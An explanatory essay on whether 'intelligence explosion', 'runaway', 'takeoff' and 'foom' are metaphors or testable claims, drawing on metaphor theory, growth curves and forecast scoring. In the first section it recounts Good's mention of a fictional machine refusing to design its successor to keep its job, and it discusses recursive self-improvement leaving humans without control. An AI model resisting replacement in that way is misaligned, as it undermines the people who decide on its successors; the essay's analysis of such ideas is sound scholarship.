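# Metaphor and literal meaning in talk of an intelligence explosion and runaway technological growth

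## The words in question and how to tell figurative from literal use

"Intelligence explosion" names a hypothetical, very rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines that can design better machines. The phrase comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the British statistician I. J. Good on how a brain-like computer might work. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" with human intelligence "left far behind". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under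 control.

Good's premises concern what a machine could do and give no rate of improvement. Suppose each machine designed a better one, but the gains halved every time, giving the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875. Every machine would improve on the last, but none would ever reach 2. That sequence is consistent with Good's premises, and only the word "explosion" rules it out. So it matters whether he meant the word as a claim about speed or just as vivid language.

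Good's punctuation suggests that he felt the word "explosion" to be borrowed. He put "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks, and did so again two paragraphs later, when he complained that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the idea. He also used them in a sentence from the same paper, reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, where he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Six years earlier, in the IBM research lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already written of an "explosion", again in quotation marks, at the point where a machine starts designing a better one. This is weak evidence, though, because he used quotation marks freely and also put them round "symbiotic", "rough paper" and "connection" in the section that introduces the phrase.

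Four other borrowed words appear in the same discussions. A "runaway" process keeps speeding up, and nobody can control it. "Takeoff", which economists borrowed from aviation before writers on AI did, is the transition from one stated level of AI capability or economic growth to a much higher one. A "singularity" in mathematics is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, and the technological singularity is a hypothetical time when progress becomes so fast that it changes the world radically. "Foom" roughly means a sudden takeoff, and AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, guesses that the word imitates the sound of a substance expanding instantly. It became common through a debate between the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). AISafety.info also warns that different people have used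 these terms with overlapping and shifting meanings.

"Intelligence explosion", the oldest of the phrases in AI use, still appears in the news in quotation marks. In September, the news site Axios published Olson's (2026) *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* under a headline in which AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion".

The plainer name for the mechanism behind much of this talk is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes it as a process in which AI systems "build, test and improve themselves". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* describes the full version as the point at which AI can repeatedly help to build stronger successors with minimal human guidance, a point the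 industry had not yet reached. The two descriptions differ over "self", because a system that designs its successor does not change itself, but the term is now used for both cases. Good had noticed this difference when he recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment.

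Neither case settles the speed. Recursive self-improvement could be gradual, or at least start that way, as AISafety.info points out, and a sudden takeoff could happen without it. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which converges and is already practised in industry, from the open-ended kind.

### A procedure for finding metaphors

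In the study of metaphor, the source is what a metaphor borrows from, such as a detonation or an aircraft, and the target is what it is applied to, here AI progress. A conventional metaphor is a figurative use so common that dictionaries list it as a sense of the word.

People differ in their intuitions about which words are metaphors at all. To reduce the guesswork, the Pragglejaz Group (2007), in *MIP*, published a "metaphor identification procedure" that works through a text word by word. The group consisted of metaphor scholars from several disciplines, and its steps are these:

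1. Read the whole text for a general understanding of it.
2. Divide it into lexical units, which are mostly single words.
3. For each unit, (a) state what it means in this context, (b) ask whether it has a more basic present-day meaning in other contexts, and (c) if it has, decide whether the two meanings contrast and whether one can understand the contextual meaning by comparison with the basic one.
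4. If both conditions in (c) hold, mark the unit as metaphorical.

A "more basic" meaning tends to be more concrete, closer to bodily action, more precise or historically older. It need not be the most frequent. When these criteria conflict, the analyst has to choose. The group's worked example is a newspaper sentence on whether Sonia Gandhi was "fit" to lead. The sense "suitable" is older than the sense "healthy", but the group took "healthy" as basic because people experience health directly in the body.

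In Good's clause, "intelligence explosion" counts as two units because a reader can work out its meaning from the parts. "Intelligence" has no more basic meaning than the one it has here, so an analyst doesn't mark it as metaphorical. "Explosion" here means a very rapid rise in the intelligence of machines, but its more basic meaning is a blast. The two meanings contrast, since no matter flies outward when one machine designs another, yet a reader can understand the rapid rise by comparing it to a blast. An analyst therefore marks "explosion" as metaphorical.

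At the end of the sentence, "left behind" means much less capable, while its more basic meaning is spatial: one traveller draws away and another stays back. "Far" is likewise a word of distance. Both are metaphors, but they belong to a different picture from the explosion, one in which humans and machines move along the same road and differ only in how far they have got. Good did not put these words in quotation marks. Metaphors like these are common in ordinary prose, so finding one in a forecast is no objection to the forecast. In *Metaphor in usage*, Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2010) applied a variant of the procedure to four samples of British English averaging 47,000 words each and found that about one lexical unit in seven and a half was related to metaphor.

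*The Runaway AI Train*, from the newsletter hypernovelty, uses "a runaway feedback loop" for what could follow once AI systems match human AI researchers. The adjective "runaway" has three senses in Oxford Learner's Dictionaries. It can describe a person who has left without telling anyone, an animal or vehicle that its owner, rider or driver does not control, or something that happens very easily or quickly and that nobody can control, as in "runaway inflation". The last sense fits the context. The other two are more concrete, so an analyst can mark the word as metaphorical without choosing between them, though the train in the title favours the vehicle. "Loop" is also metaphorical, because its basic meaning is a shape, such as a bend in a piece of string, but here it means a sequence of causes that returns to its starting point. "Feedback", which names the mechanism, is literal. It means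 the return of a system's output to its input, and the newsletter describes AI systems contributing to the research that produces AI systems. The word has no more basic present-day meaning to contrast with this one.

Six analysts from the Pragglejaz Group independently applied the procedure to a news text of 676 words and a conversation of 668. They agreed unanimously on some 85 per cent of the words, mostly because they all found most words unmetaphorical. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, they scored 0.72 for the news text and 0.62 for the conversation, which is marginally reliable by a common standard. The number of words each analyst marked as metaphorical in the news text ranged from 78 to 125. Much of the disagreement was over prepositions, and the analysts resolved many of their differences through discussion. A noun like "explosion" is among the easiest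 cases for the procedure because its first sense is concrete.

The group also made no claim about what a writer intended, and it stressed that an unmarked word can still be figurative in some other way, such as exaggeration.

### One word, three statuses

The procedure is difficult to apply to "explosion", which has meant rapid increase for so long that dictionaries list that sense. After the sense of a blast, Oxford Learner's Dictionaries gives "a large, sudden or rapid increase in the amount or number of something", with "a population explosion" as an example. Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of explosion* has "a sudden and very fast increase". A defender of Good could reply that Good was using an English word in one of its ordinary senses, and that there is nothing to decode.

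The Pragglejaz Group distinguished conventional metaphors from dead ones. "Pedigree" comes from the French for a crane's foot, whose shape resembles the lines of a family tree, but speakers today don't know about the crane, so the metaphor is dead. "Grasp" in the sense of "understand" is just as familiar, but every speaker also knows the grasp of a hand and can still make the comparison, so an analyst marks the word as metaphorical. "Explosion" is a conventional metaphor too. Merriam-Webster's *Explosion* traces the word to a Latin word for driving someone off by clapping, but an older meaning counts as basic only if people still use it, and nobody uses "explosion" that way now.

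That answer keeps the procedure usable, but the procedure then marks "explosion" as metaphorical in both "population explosion" and "intelligence explosion". It therefore cannot separate a writer who wants readers to think of a detonation from one who only means "a lot, quickly". To tell them apart, we need to distinguish three statuses a word can have in a particular text. The word is a live metaphor if readers must think about the source to work out what the writer means, a conventional metaphor if the dictionary's figurative sense is enough, and a defined technical term if the text supplies a definition, which then determines what counts as an instance.

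"Explosion" has held all three statuses. In Good's 1959 lecture it was live, or close to it. He wrote of an "explosion" without saying of what, so a listener had only the context to connect a blast with machines designing machines. He may, however, have had the population explosion in mind, in which case the use was conventional from the start. In *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, the literature on self-improving AI "has exploded". That use is plainly conventional, since "has grown very fast" would mean the same. The third status appears in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It describes an intelligence explosion as a compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Its summary puts the phrase in quotation marks twice, then drops them once the definition is in place.

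A technical term can work in phrases where the metaphor it came from would seem odd. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of a "controlled intelligence explosion". The phrase suggests bomb disposal if the reader pictures a blast, but as a technical term it means that people steer the process of machine improvement towards good ends.

Confusion begins when a writer uses the word in one sense and a reader takes it in another. According to AISafety.info, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" and also predicts a slow takeoff. These views are consistent if the term means AI that creates smarter AI in a repeating cycle, as AISafety.info explains it, because such a cycle can start slowly. They will seem contradictory to a reader who relies on Merriam-Webster, where an explosion is both sudden and very fast. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries has "sudden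 or rapid", which would fit a slow start, so even the conventional sense doesn't settle whether an explosion has to begin abruptly.

A definition does not guarantee agreement either. GovAI defines the event by its speed, AISafety.info by its mechanism, and one could occur without the other. Restating the metaphor in sober terms may also introduce a new one. Yudkowsky, the theorist in the foom debate, quoted Good's paragraph at the start of a paper and headed that section "The Intelligence Explosion: Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment". The words after the colon describe the explosion in terms of growth rates, but "reinvestment" is a metaphor from finance.

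### The shapes of growth

"Rapid increase" covers very different curves, which have exact names in mathematics. Linear growth adds a fixed amount per unit of time. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor per unit of time, so its doubling time is constant. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth whose curve becomes vertical at a finite date, called its finite-time singularity, when the equation gives an infinite value. Some super-exponential curves have no such singularity. In double-exponential growth, for instance, the exponent itself grows exponentially, but the value is finite at every date.

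The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after five years. If *t* is the time in years, the linear quantity is 1 + *t*/5, the exponential one is 2 to the power *t*/5, and the hyperbolic one is 10/(10 − *t*).

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.48 | 10 |
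| 9.9 | 2.98 | 3.94 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

Measurements at year 0 and year 5 could not distinguish the three quantities. Between those years the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest, but a reading at year 2.5 would need to be accurate to within a few per cent to tell them apart. By year 9 the hyperbolic value is almost three times the exponential one.

The three cases differ in how growth depends on size. In the linear case the yearly gain is the same at any size, while in the exponential case it is proportional to the size, so a quantity twice as large gains twice as much. In the hyperbolic case the gain is proportional to the square of the size, so a quantity twice as large gains four times as much. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before: 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to exactly 10 years, so the curve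 reaches infinity at that point. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anything that has followed such a curve must depart from it before then.

The meaning of "exponential" has changed in the opposite direction from that of "explosion". It began as an exact term, and many people now use it for anything that grows fast. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential" to "the singularity". Taken strictly, his phrase is more modest, because it implies a constant doubling time and no final date. GovAI's definition of an intelligence explosion is also compatible with exponential growth. If some measure of AI progress doubled every year and then began to double every month, years of progress would fit into months, but growth would be exponential both before and after the change.

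An exponential curve has no special point where it stops creeping along and shoots up, although people often say it has such a bend, or "knee". If the exponential column of the table is drawn on a square chart that ends at year 50, the line looks almost flat at first and then rises, with its sharpest turn at about year 34. If the same numbers are drawn on a square chart that ends at year 100, the sharpest turn moves to about year 79, and year 34 lies on a stretch that looks flat. The sharpest turn always falls where the drawn line climbs at an angle of about 35 degrees, and the angle at any given year depends on how the axes are scaled.

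A logarithmic vertical axis solves this problem, because equal distances on it stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100) instead of equal amounts. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, while hyperbolic growth still curves upwards until it is vertical at year 10. If doubling every year changed to doubling every month, the chart would show a real kink where the line became twelve times as steep.

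## What a metaphor says, according to philosophers of language

"There will be an intelligence explosion" is compatible with several of these curves and doesn't specify which one. Philosophers of language disagree about what such a sentence states, and their theories give different answers to whether a forecaster who said it could be scored. Scoring requires a proposition that turns out true or false, and the probability the forecaster gave it. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it did not.

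The sentence has no date, so events could confirm it but never refute it, and no theory of metaphor can fix that. If the forecaster adds "by the end of 2035", most of the remaining difficulty comes from the word "explosion".

### Whether the word has a second meaning

Max Black introduced his "interaction view" in the paper *Metaphor* (1955). In "Man is a wolf", the main subject is man, and the speaker uses a second subject, the wolf, to help describe him. Readers have commonplace beliefs about wolves, which may be false, and they apply to man the ones that can be made to fit. This emphasizes some features of man and plays down others.

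The commonplaces about explosions include that they are sudden, that a spark sets them off, that nobody can stop them once they start, that they destroy what is near, and that they are soon over. A reader of the test sentence can carry over the suddenness and treat the first machine able to design a better one as the spark. The reader leaves out the noise and flying debris, along with features of AI progress that have no counterpart in a blast, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory. A reader with Good's ultraintelligent machine in mind may well also leave out that explosions are soon over, even though this is as familiar as their speed.

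On Black's view, the sentence is true if the implications the reader rightly carries over are true, but it isn't obvious which implications those are. In *More about metaphor*, Black (1977) accepted that one metaphorical statement can properly receive different and even partly conflicting readings, and he wrote of an "inescapable indeterminacy". He thought there could be no dictionary of metaphors, because a metaphor breaks the rules of the language and no rule can tell people how to break rules creatively. He also distinguished a metaphor-theme, such as "the metaphor of education as sheepherding", from a metaphorical statement, which includes as much of the setting as a hearer needs to grasp what the speaker meant. By that standard, the bare test sentence is little more than a theme, while Good's paragraph is a statement because it includes the machine, its successors and the people left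 behind. A judge could score a forecaster on a statement of that kind, but only after choosing one reading.

Donald Davidson's *What Metaphors Mean* (1978) is the best-known attack on this view. Davidson asked why, if a metaphor has a special content, that content is so hard to write down. Black had answered that anyone who paraphrases a metaphor literally says too much, with the wrong emphasis, and loses some of the insight. Davidson saw no reason why a clever enough writer could not come as close as anyone pleased. Black's answer has some force here, because the list "fast, triggered, irreversible, destructive" gives four claims equal weight, while a reader of the metaphor may take the first as the point and the rest as background. But a judge can still score the claims, whatever their emphasis.

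Davidson held that metaphors mean what their words literally mean and nothing more. On that view, the test sentence forecasts a blast made of intelligence. That forecast is false, so anyone who gave it 90 per cent would score 0.81 however AI developed, and a sceptic who said "There will be no intelligence explosion" would be right. Davidson also held that all similes are true, because everything is like everything else in some respect. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to "There will be something like an explosion of intelligence" would therefore always score 0.01. None of these results would reflect anyone's knowledge of AI.

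Davidson did not think any of this counted against metaphor. He rejected the older tradition that dismissed it as merely emotive, and he thought it legitimate in science and law. He held that metaphor is something people do with words that already have their meanings. A metaphor can make someone appreciate a fact without expressing it, as a joke or a bump on the head can. There is no limit to what a metaphor brings to people's attention, and much of that has no propositional form, just as no proposition expresses what someone sees when they see an ambiguous drawing as a duck.

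The test sentence isn't automatically false if "explosion" is taken in its other dictionary sense, a large and sudden or rapid increase. By Davidson's reasoning, this is a second literal meaning. He discussed "He was burned up", which once made people picture smoke coming out of a man's ears and now has a second sense in which it only means that he was very angry. He added that bottles now literally have mouths. In the second sense of "explosion", the test sentence is true if machine intelligence increases enough, and quickly enough. But dictionaries don't specify how much or how fast, so a judge still couldn't settle a middling case, even with the word taken literally.

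Davidson's theory fits badly with how people argue. Suppose one economist says that there will be an intelligence explosion and another replies that there won't, because factories take years to build. They disagree, and each can produce evidence. On Davidson's theory, the first economist's sentence is false simply because intelligence can't literally explode, but neither economist would think that settles the argument. Davidson could reply that they are arguing over thoughts that the metaphor inspired, and he did allow that such thoughts are true or false. That keeps the theory consistent, but it makes the forecast part of each hearer's thoughts rather than part of what the sentence says, and the forecast would differ from one hearer to the next. He also conceded that calling a man a pig can be an insult "and so be an assertion", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the speaker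 says nothing beyond the literal falsehood that the man is a pig. *Davidson on Metaphor* finds "puzzling inconsistencies" in the essay but reads it overall as a radical noncognitivism, roughly the view that metaphors convey no content of their own. Black (1979) replied that if Davidson was right, much of the writing on metaphor might as well go "to the flames".

### What the speaker means by it

John Searle, in *Metaphor* (1979), agreed with Davidson that words in a metaphor keep their ordinary meanings. He attributed the second meaning to the speaker. In the simplest case, someone says "S is P" and means "S is R". A person who says "Sally is a block of ice" means that Sally is extremely unemotional and unresponsive, and the metaphorical assertion is true if and only if that paraphrase is true. The test sentence fits this pattern if we reword it as "the growth of machine intelligence (S)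 will be an explosion (P)", by which the forecaster means that the growth will be R. Perhaps R is "so fast that ten years' progress takes one". A judge can score the forecast once the forecaster says what R is.

Searle's account belongs to a tradition that began with Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice observed that hearers assume a speaker is trying to be truthful, informative and relevant. Nobody can take "You're the cream in my coffee" literally, so the hearer looks for something else that a cooperative speaker might want to get across. This works well when only one thing comes to mind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* points out that people can often paraphrase the same metaphor plausibly in substantively different ways. If asked what R is in the test sentence, some readers might name a speed, others a size, others a loss of control. The forecaster may never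 have chosen between these, in which case the judge can't recover R by asking, because there was no definite R.

In Searle's defence, literal sentences can be indeterminate too. "The cat is on the mat" has definite truth conditions only given assumptions that nobody states. If the cat and the mat are floating in outer space with no up or down, it's unclear whether the cat is on the mat. "AI research will go ten times faster" is about as literal as a forecast gets, and its truth still depends on what people count as AI research. Metaphor differs greatly in degree, though, because the cat sentence becomes unclear only in very unusual circumstances, while ten ordinary years of AI progress could make it unclear whether the test sentence is true.

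Merrie Bergmann's *Metaphorical Assertions* (1982) argues that people use metaphors to assert things. On her account, what a speaker asserts depends on which characteristics associated with the metaphorical word are salient in the context. This bears on Davidson's point about endlessness. A critic who studies a metaphor in isolation can go on finding readings forever, but a speaker in a particular conversation may still have asserted something specific. If someone asks how fast AI will improve in the 2030s and the forecaster answers with the test sentence, the salient characteristic of explosions is their speed. If the question is whether governments could stop the process, the salient characteristic is that nobody can stop an explosion once it has started. The same sentence makes a different forecast in each case, so a judge would need to know the question to score the answer.

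Context often leaves more than one characteristic salient, and a headline has hardly any context. This is consistent with Bergmann's position, since a vague assertion is still an assertion. If machines were no more capable in 2035 than they are today, the forecast would be false on every reading anyone has proposed. A judge could score the forecast in that case and in cases at the other extreme, but would have to leave the cases in between undecided.

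### Adjusted concepts and mappings

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory began as a reworking of Grice. It treats metaphor as a dramatic form of the loose talk people use most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, a hearer starts with the utterance, adds the assumptions that come most easily to mind, and draws consequences, keeping those that seem new, credible and worth having. The hearer stops when the results justify the effort. A commuter who reads the test sentence on a phone might stop at "AI will get better very quickly". A chip designer might go on to infer that doubling times will shorten and that demand for chips will exceed supply. The speaker is committed to the consequences she could expect her audience to draw, so she is strongly committed to the commuter's conclusion and only weakly, if at all, to the designer's conclusion about demand.

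In later work by Sperber and Wilson, and in Robyn Carston's fuller version (2002), the adjusted concept is part of the proposition that the speaker expresses. The hearer loosens or enriches the concept to suit the occasion, and relevance theorists mark the result with a star. The forecaster thus says that there will be an intelligence EXPLOSION* by 2035, which is true if something that fits that concept happens by then. In a discussion of Good's paper, EXPLOSION* might cover any process in which each machine hastens the arrival of the next. Under a headline about a new chatbot, it might cover any startling jump in ability. The forecast can be checked in principle, but the judge first has to decide exactly what the concept covers, because the star doesn't specify this.

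The philosopher Elisabeth Camp disputes that the adjusted content is part of what the speaker says. Defenders of the adjusted-concept view rely on the test that if a hearer can reject a content by replying "No, that's not so", the speaker must have said it. But people also say "It wasn't warm, it was sweltering", although sweltering weather is warm, because they object to "warm" as too weak a word. The test is therefore unreliable, since a hearer can deny something the speaker never said. A relevance theorist can reply that adjustment occurs throughout ordinary speech, so any line between literal saying and metaphorical implying would be arbitrary. Charles Travis, who also thinks that context shapes what people say, illustrates this by asking whether you are at home when your house has just slid down the hill with you in it.

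The dispute makes little difference to how a forecast is scored, because both sides hold the forecaster to the adjusted content. But it does affect her excuses, since "I never said that" is a better excuse if she only implied the claim.

The theories so far treat metaphor as something people do with language, the traditional conception, which Reimer and Camp also adopt in *Metaphor*. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) treats it as a matter of thought. A conceptual metaphor is a habit of thinking about one kind of thing in terms of another. When people think of love as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to a vehicle, and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. This habit underlies many expressions, such as "we're at a crossroads" and "we're spinning our wheels". A mapping for the test sentence might pair the first self-improving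 machine with a spark, the research it could do with fuel, and humanity with the people standing nearby. Good's phrase "left far behind" belongs to a different mapping, based on travel along a road.

A mapping is a habit of thought, so it is neither true nor false. A sentence that expresses a metaphorical thought can be true, but Lakoff and Johnson held that truth depends on how people understand a situation, and that metaphors supply part of that understanding. A judge who thinks of progress as travel might therefore assess the test sentence differently from a forecaster who thinks of progress as an explosion. To agree on a score, they would need a measure both accept, such as the time AI takes to master a given set of tasks, and the score would then no longer depend on either mapping.

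The phrase alone is poor evidence that a speaker has the habit, since someone can write that a literature "has exploded" without thinking of blasts. Lakoff and Johnson's evidence was that the expressions come in families, which suggests looking at what else the speaker says. A forecaster who goes on from "explosion" to doubling times is probably not reasoning with the mapping, but one who goes on to fuses, sparks and blast radius probably is, and may have adopted inferences from it that nobody has examined.

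### Assertion and perspective together

In *An Irenic Idea about Metaphor*, William Lycan judges that Davidson and Searle each face strong objections from the other's point of view, and he proposes a synthesis. Camp's work also combines ideas that the two sides had kept separate. In *Metaphor and That Certain ‘Je Ne Sais Quoi’*, Camp describes philosophers as drawn to one of two extremes. Admirers of metaphor tend to believe that it does something fundamentally different from literal speech, which no translation could capture. Analytic philosophers tend to assume that any genuine content can be put literally, and often conclude that metaphor is dispensable.

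In a later paper on metaphorical insults, Camp (2017) starts from the familiar observation that metaphors lead hearers to see their subjects in a way that goes beyond any particular proposition. She then argues that these insults use such perspectives in speech acts with assertoric force, meaning that the speaker commits herself to a claim. If we treat the test sentence in the same way, the forecaster asserts that machine intelligence will rise very rapidly and also offers a way of looking at that rise. Someone who adopts this perspective will ask what could set the process off, how close we are to that moment and whether there is any shelter. Someone who thinks of the same rise as compound interest will ask about the rate, though the two may agree on every number. The judge scores only the assertion, because the perspective can be helpful or misleading but has no truth value to compare with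 an outcome.

Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone, who defend a version of Davidson's view, would deny that there is an assertion here. They compare metaphors with jokes. Both need a speaker and an audience to cooperate, but the aim is to enjoy or explore something together, which takes more than adding a proposition to what the participants take for granted. This describes some metaphors well, but it is less convincing when the test sentence answers a question about the 2030s, because the questioner wanted information and would feel cheated to hear that the forecaster had supplied none. The insults also support Camp here, since a man who is called a pig does not usually take it as an invitation to explore a comparison.

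Her account suits forecasts better than its rivals do, because it keeps a claim for the judge to score and also explains why two people can agree on that claim and still feel that they disagree. But it lacks a rule for separating claim from perspective in a given sentence. A forecaster may mean that nobody could stop the rise, which is a further claim that should be scored, or the thought of a blast may merely make her uneasy about stopping it, which should not be. Only the forecaster can say which is the case, and she may not have decided.

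### What a paraphrase loses

Coleridge thought the infallible test of a faultless style was that nobody could put it into other words of the same language without harming the meaning. The critic Cleanth Brooks later called the attempt to do this with poetry "the heresy of paraphrase". Against them, the philosopher Stanley Cavell offered a paraphrase of Romeo's "Juliet is the sun": she is the warmth of his world, his day begins with her, he can grow only in her nourishment, "and so on". Cavell added that being unable to give such an explanation would be an excellent reason to think he didn't know what Romeo meant. He also thought the "and so on" significant, because it shows that there is more to draw from the metaphor.

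Searle admitted that a paraphrase loses something even when the metaphor is as feeble as "Sally is a block of ice", though it keeps the same truth conditions. Davidson held that a metaphor has no message to paraphrase, and that words are "the wrong currency to exchange for a picture". The two positions differ less in practice than in theory, because Davidson agreed that further words can bring out a metaphor's point, and Searle agreed that a speaker who uses a metaphor does more than assert its paraphrase.

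For a forecast, we can use a bet to test whether what a paraphrase loses matters. Two people might write out a paraphrase of the test sentence, with a date and a measure of progress, and give it the same probability, though one still likes the word "explosion" and the other prefers "acceleration". If they can find nothing about the future to bet on, whatever the paraphrase lost was not part of the forecast. But if, for example, only one of them expects that governments will be unable to intervene, they can bet on that. The paraphrase was then incomplete, and they should write down that expectation as a second forecast. Anything covered by Cavell's "and so on" likewise has to be written out before it can be scored.

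A reader who takes in "explosion" all at once has no occasion to work out how probable its implications are together, as she could if they were written out separately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to a very rapid rise in machine intelligence, an even chance that such a rise would be unstoppable, and an even chance that an unstoppable one would do great harm. The three claims together have a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Each further implication makes the picture more vivid, but it lowers the probability of the whole forecast or at best leaves it unchanged.

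So the loss doesn't affect the score, but it can affect the work done before a forecast exists. Someone who thinks in terms of sparks may look for a threshold that nobody else has thought to measure. Some metaphors also fill a gap where the language has no literal expression, as Searle noted of "The ship ploughed the sea". Richard Boyd and Mary Hesse gave metaphor a similar role in the making of scientific theories. "Intelligence explosion" filled such a gap in 1965 but no longer does, because "recursive self-improvement" names the mechanism and the vocabulary of growth curves describes the speed.

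### Retreating from a strong reading to a weak one

The test sentence has a strong paraphrase and a weak one. In the strong version, there will be a year before the end of 2035 in which AI systems, with no human help, make as much AI progress as was made in the previous ten years. In the weak version, there will be a year before the end of 2035 in which AI systems contribute to AI research and progress is faster than its average over the previous ten years. Given an agreed measure of progress, any year that satisfies the strong version also satisfies the weak one, but a year in which people did most of the research, AI systems did the rest, and progress was 10 per cent faster than the average would satisfy only the weak one.

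Suppose a forecaster uses the test sentence in an article about the end of human control over events. A critic objects that experiments take time and factories take longer, so ten years' progress could not happen in one year. The forecaster answers that she only meant that AI would speed up AI research. The critic accepts this and drops the objection. The forecaster does not change the article, and its next reader takes it to make the stronger claim.

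Whether she has done anything wrong depends on what she committed herself to. If Searle is right, that depends on what she meant when she wrote the sentence, so if she meant the strong version, she is now misreporting her own meaning. This is hard to prove, and Davidson made the same point about a man who says "Lattimore's a Communist", intending a lie, and can always try to excuse himself by calling it a metaphor. According to relevance theory, she can fairly disown a conclusion that only a few readers would draw, but not one she could expect most readers to draw from an article about the end of human control.

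Another excuse is that she only implied the strong version. In the abstract of a forthcoming paper, which PhilArchive lists among the citations of Bergmann's article, Javier González de Prado argues that the rule for assertions is social and applies to what speakers openly add to the shared record of a conversation. In his view, implicatures that stay off the record are not subject to such norms. This would excuse a hint, but it is a weaker excuse for a sentence that states an article's main conclusion, because the author put that sentence on the record herself.

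The retreat is even easier when a word has two established senses. Davidson recounts that when searchers sighted Ernest Hemingway's wrecked plane in Africa, the *New York Mirror* ran the headline "Hemingway Lost in Africa", using "lost" to suggest that he was dead. When he turned out to be alive, the paper kept the headline and let readers take it literally. A writer who uses "explosion" can likewise fall back on the dictionary sense of a rapid increase.

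Some people have meant something gradual all along, as Christiano did when he predicted a slow takeoff. But the forecaster in the example offered her weak reading only after the critic had attacked the strong one.

Camp observes in the abstract of her paper on insults that merely understanding a metaphor can make a hearer complicit in it, and that denying the speaker's claim does not easily undo this. Davidson noted in passing that the negation of a metaphor always seems to be a potential metaphor too. A critic who writes "There will be no intelligence explosion" rejects the claim but still asks readers to think of AI progress as the sort of thing that might explode.

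Choosing a reading after the event also makes the scores unreliable. Suppose the forecaster gave the test sentence 90 per cent and the critic gave it 10, and that by the end of 2035 the weak version has come true and the strong one has not. On the weak reading she scores 0.01 and he scores 0.81, and on the strong reading the scores are reversed. If each picks the reading that suits them, both can claim 0.01 for opposite forecasts of the same sentence. A judge could say which had done better only if the two had written down a shared reading beforehand.

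## How to tell whether a metaphor carries a testable claim

To agree on what the metaphor means before the event, the forecaster and her critic would have to decide which features of an explosion she expects AI progress to share, and what anyone would observe if she were right. Theories of analogy explain how people draw predictions from comparisons. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a way to make such predictions exact.

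### How an analogy yields predictions

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, sorted the features of a source into three groups in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). The positive analogy contains the features that the target shares, the negative analogy those it lacks, and the neutral analogy those nobody has checked yet. One of her examples compares gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, so motion and collision belong to the positive analogy. Molecules have no colour, so the colours of the balls belong to the negative analogy. When physicists first made the comparison, they did not know how much of the mechanics of colliding balls applied to molecules, so the untested parts belonged to the neutral analogy.

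Predictions come from the neutral analogy. Suppose molecules bounce around a box like balls that never lose speed. If the box were half as long, each molecule would hit the end walls twice as often and just as hard as before, so the pressure on those walls would double. Physicists already knew that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. But James Clerk Maxwell also used this picture to predict that the viscosity of a gas hardly depends on its density, which nobody expected, and his experiments confirmed it. In a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, Hesse explains that extending an analogy suggests extensions of the theory because "more is known about the analogy than is known about the subject matter".

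Checking a feature can also show that it belongs to the negative analogy. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had electrons circling a nucleus in fixed orbits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model's early success showed that it had positive analogies to real hydrogen atoms, but its neutral analogies proved negative for atoms with more than one electron. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022), a study of the economist Irving Fisher's models of money, argues that Hesse's account omits the importance of negative features. Forecasters often omit these features too. If a forecaster lists only the ways AI progress resembles an explosion, readers have to guess whether it will also end quickly.

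Hesse's groups do not predict which features a reader will transfer. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people mainly transfer relations between objects rather than the objects' attributes. When someone compares an atom to the solar system, the hearer ignores the sun's heat and colour and keeps the idea that a heavy centre attracts lighter bodies, which revolve around it. These relations form a system because the attraction helps to explain the revolving. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people prefer to transfer such systems, in which causal or mathematical relations connect the parts.

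Gentner's theory describes how people use an analogy, but the target may not have the structure the analogy suggests. A connected system of relations is easier to test than a list of separate likenesses, because an investigator who finds that the cause is missing has a reason to doubt the effect. But it can also lead a reader to infer more than the evidence supports. Someone with good evidence that one machine helps to design the next may accept the rest of the explosion, including the claim that nobody can stop it, because it belongs to the same causal picture.

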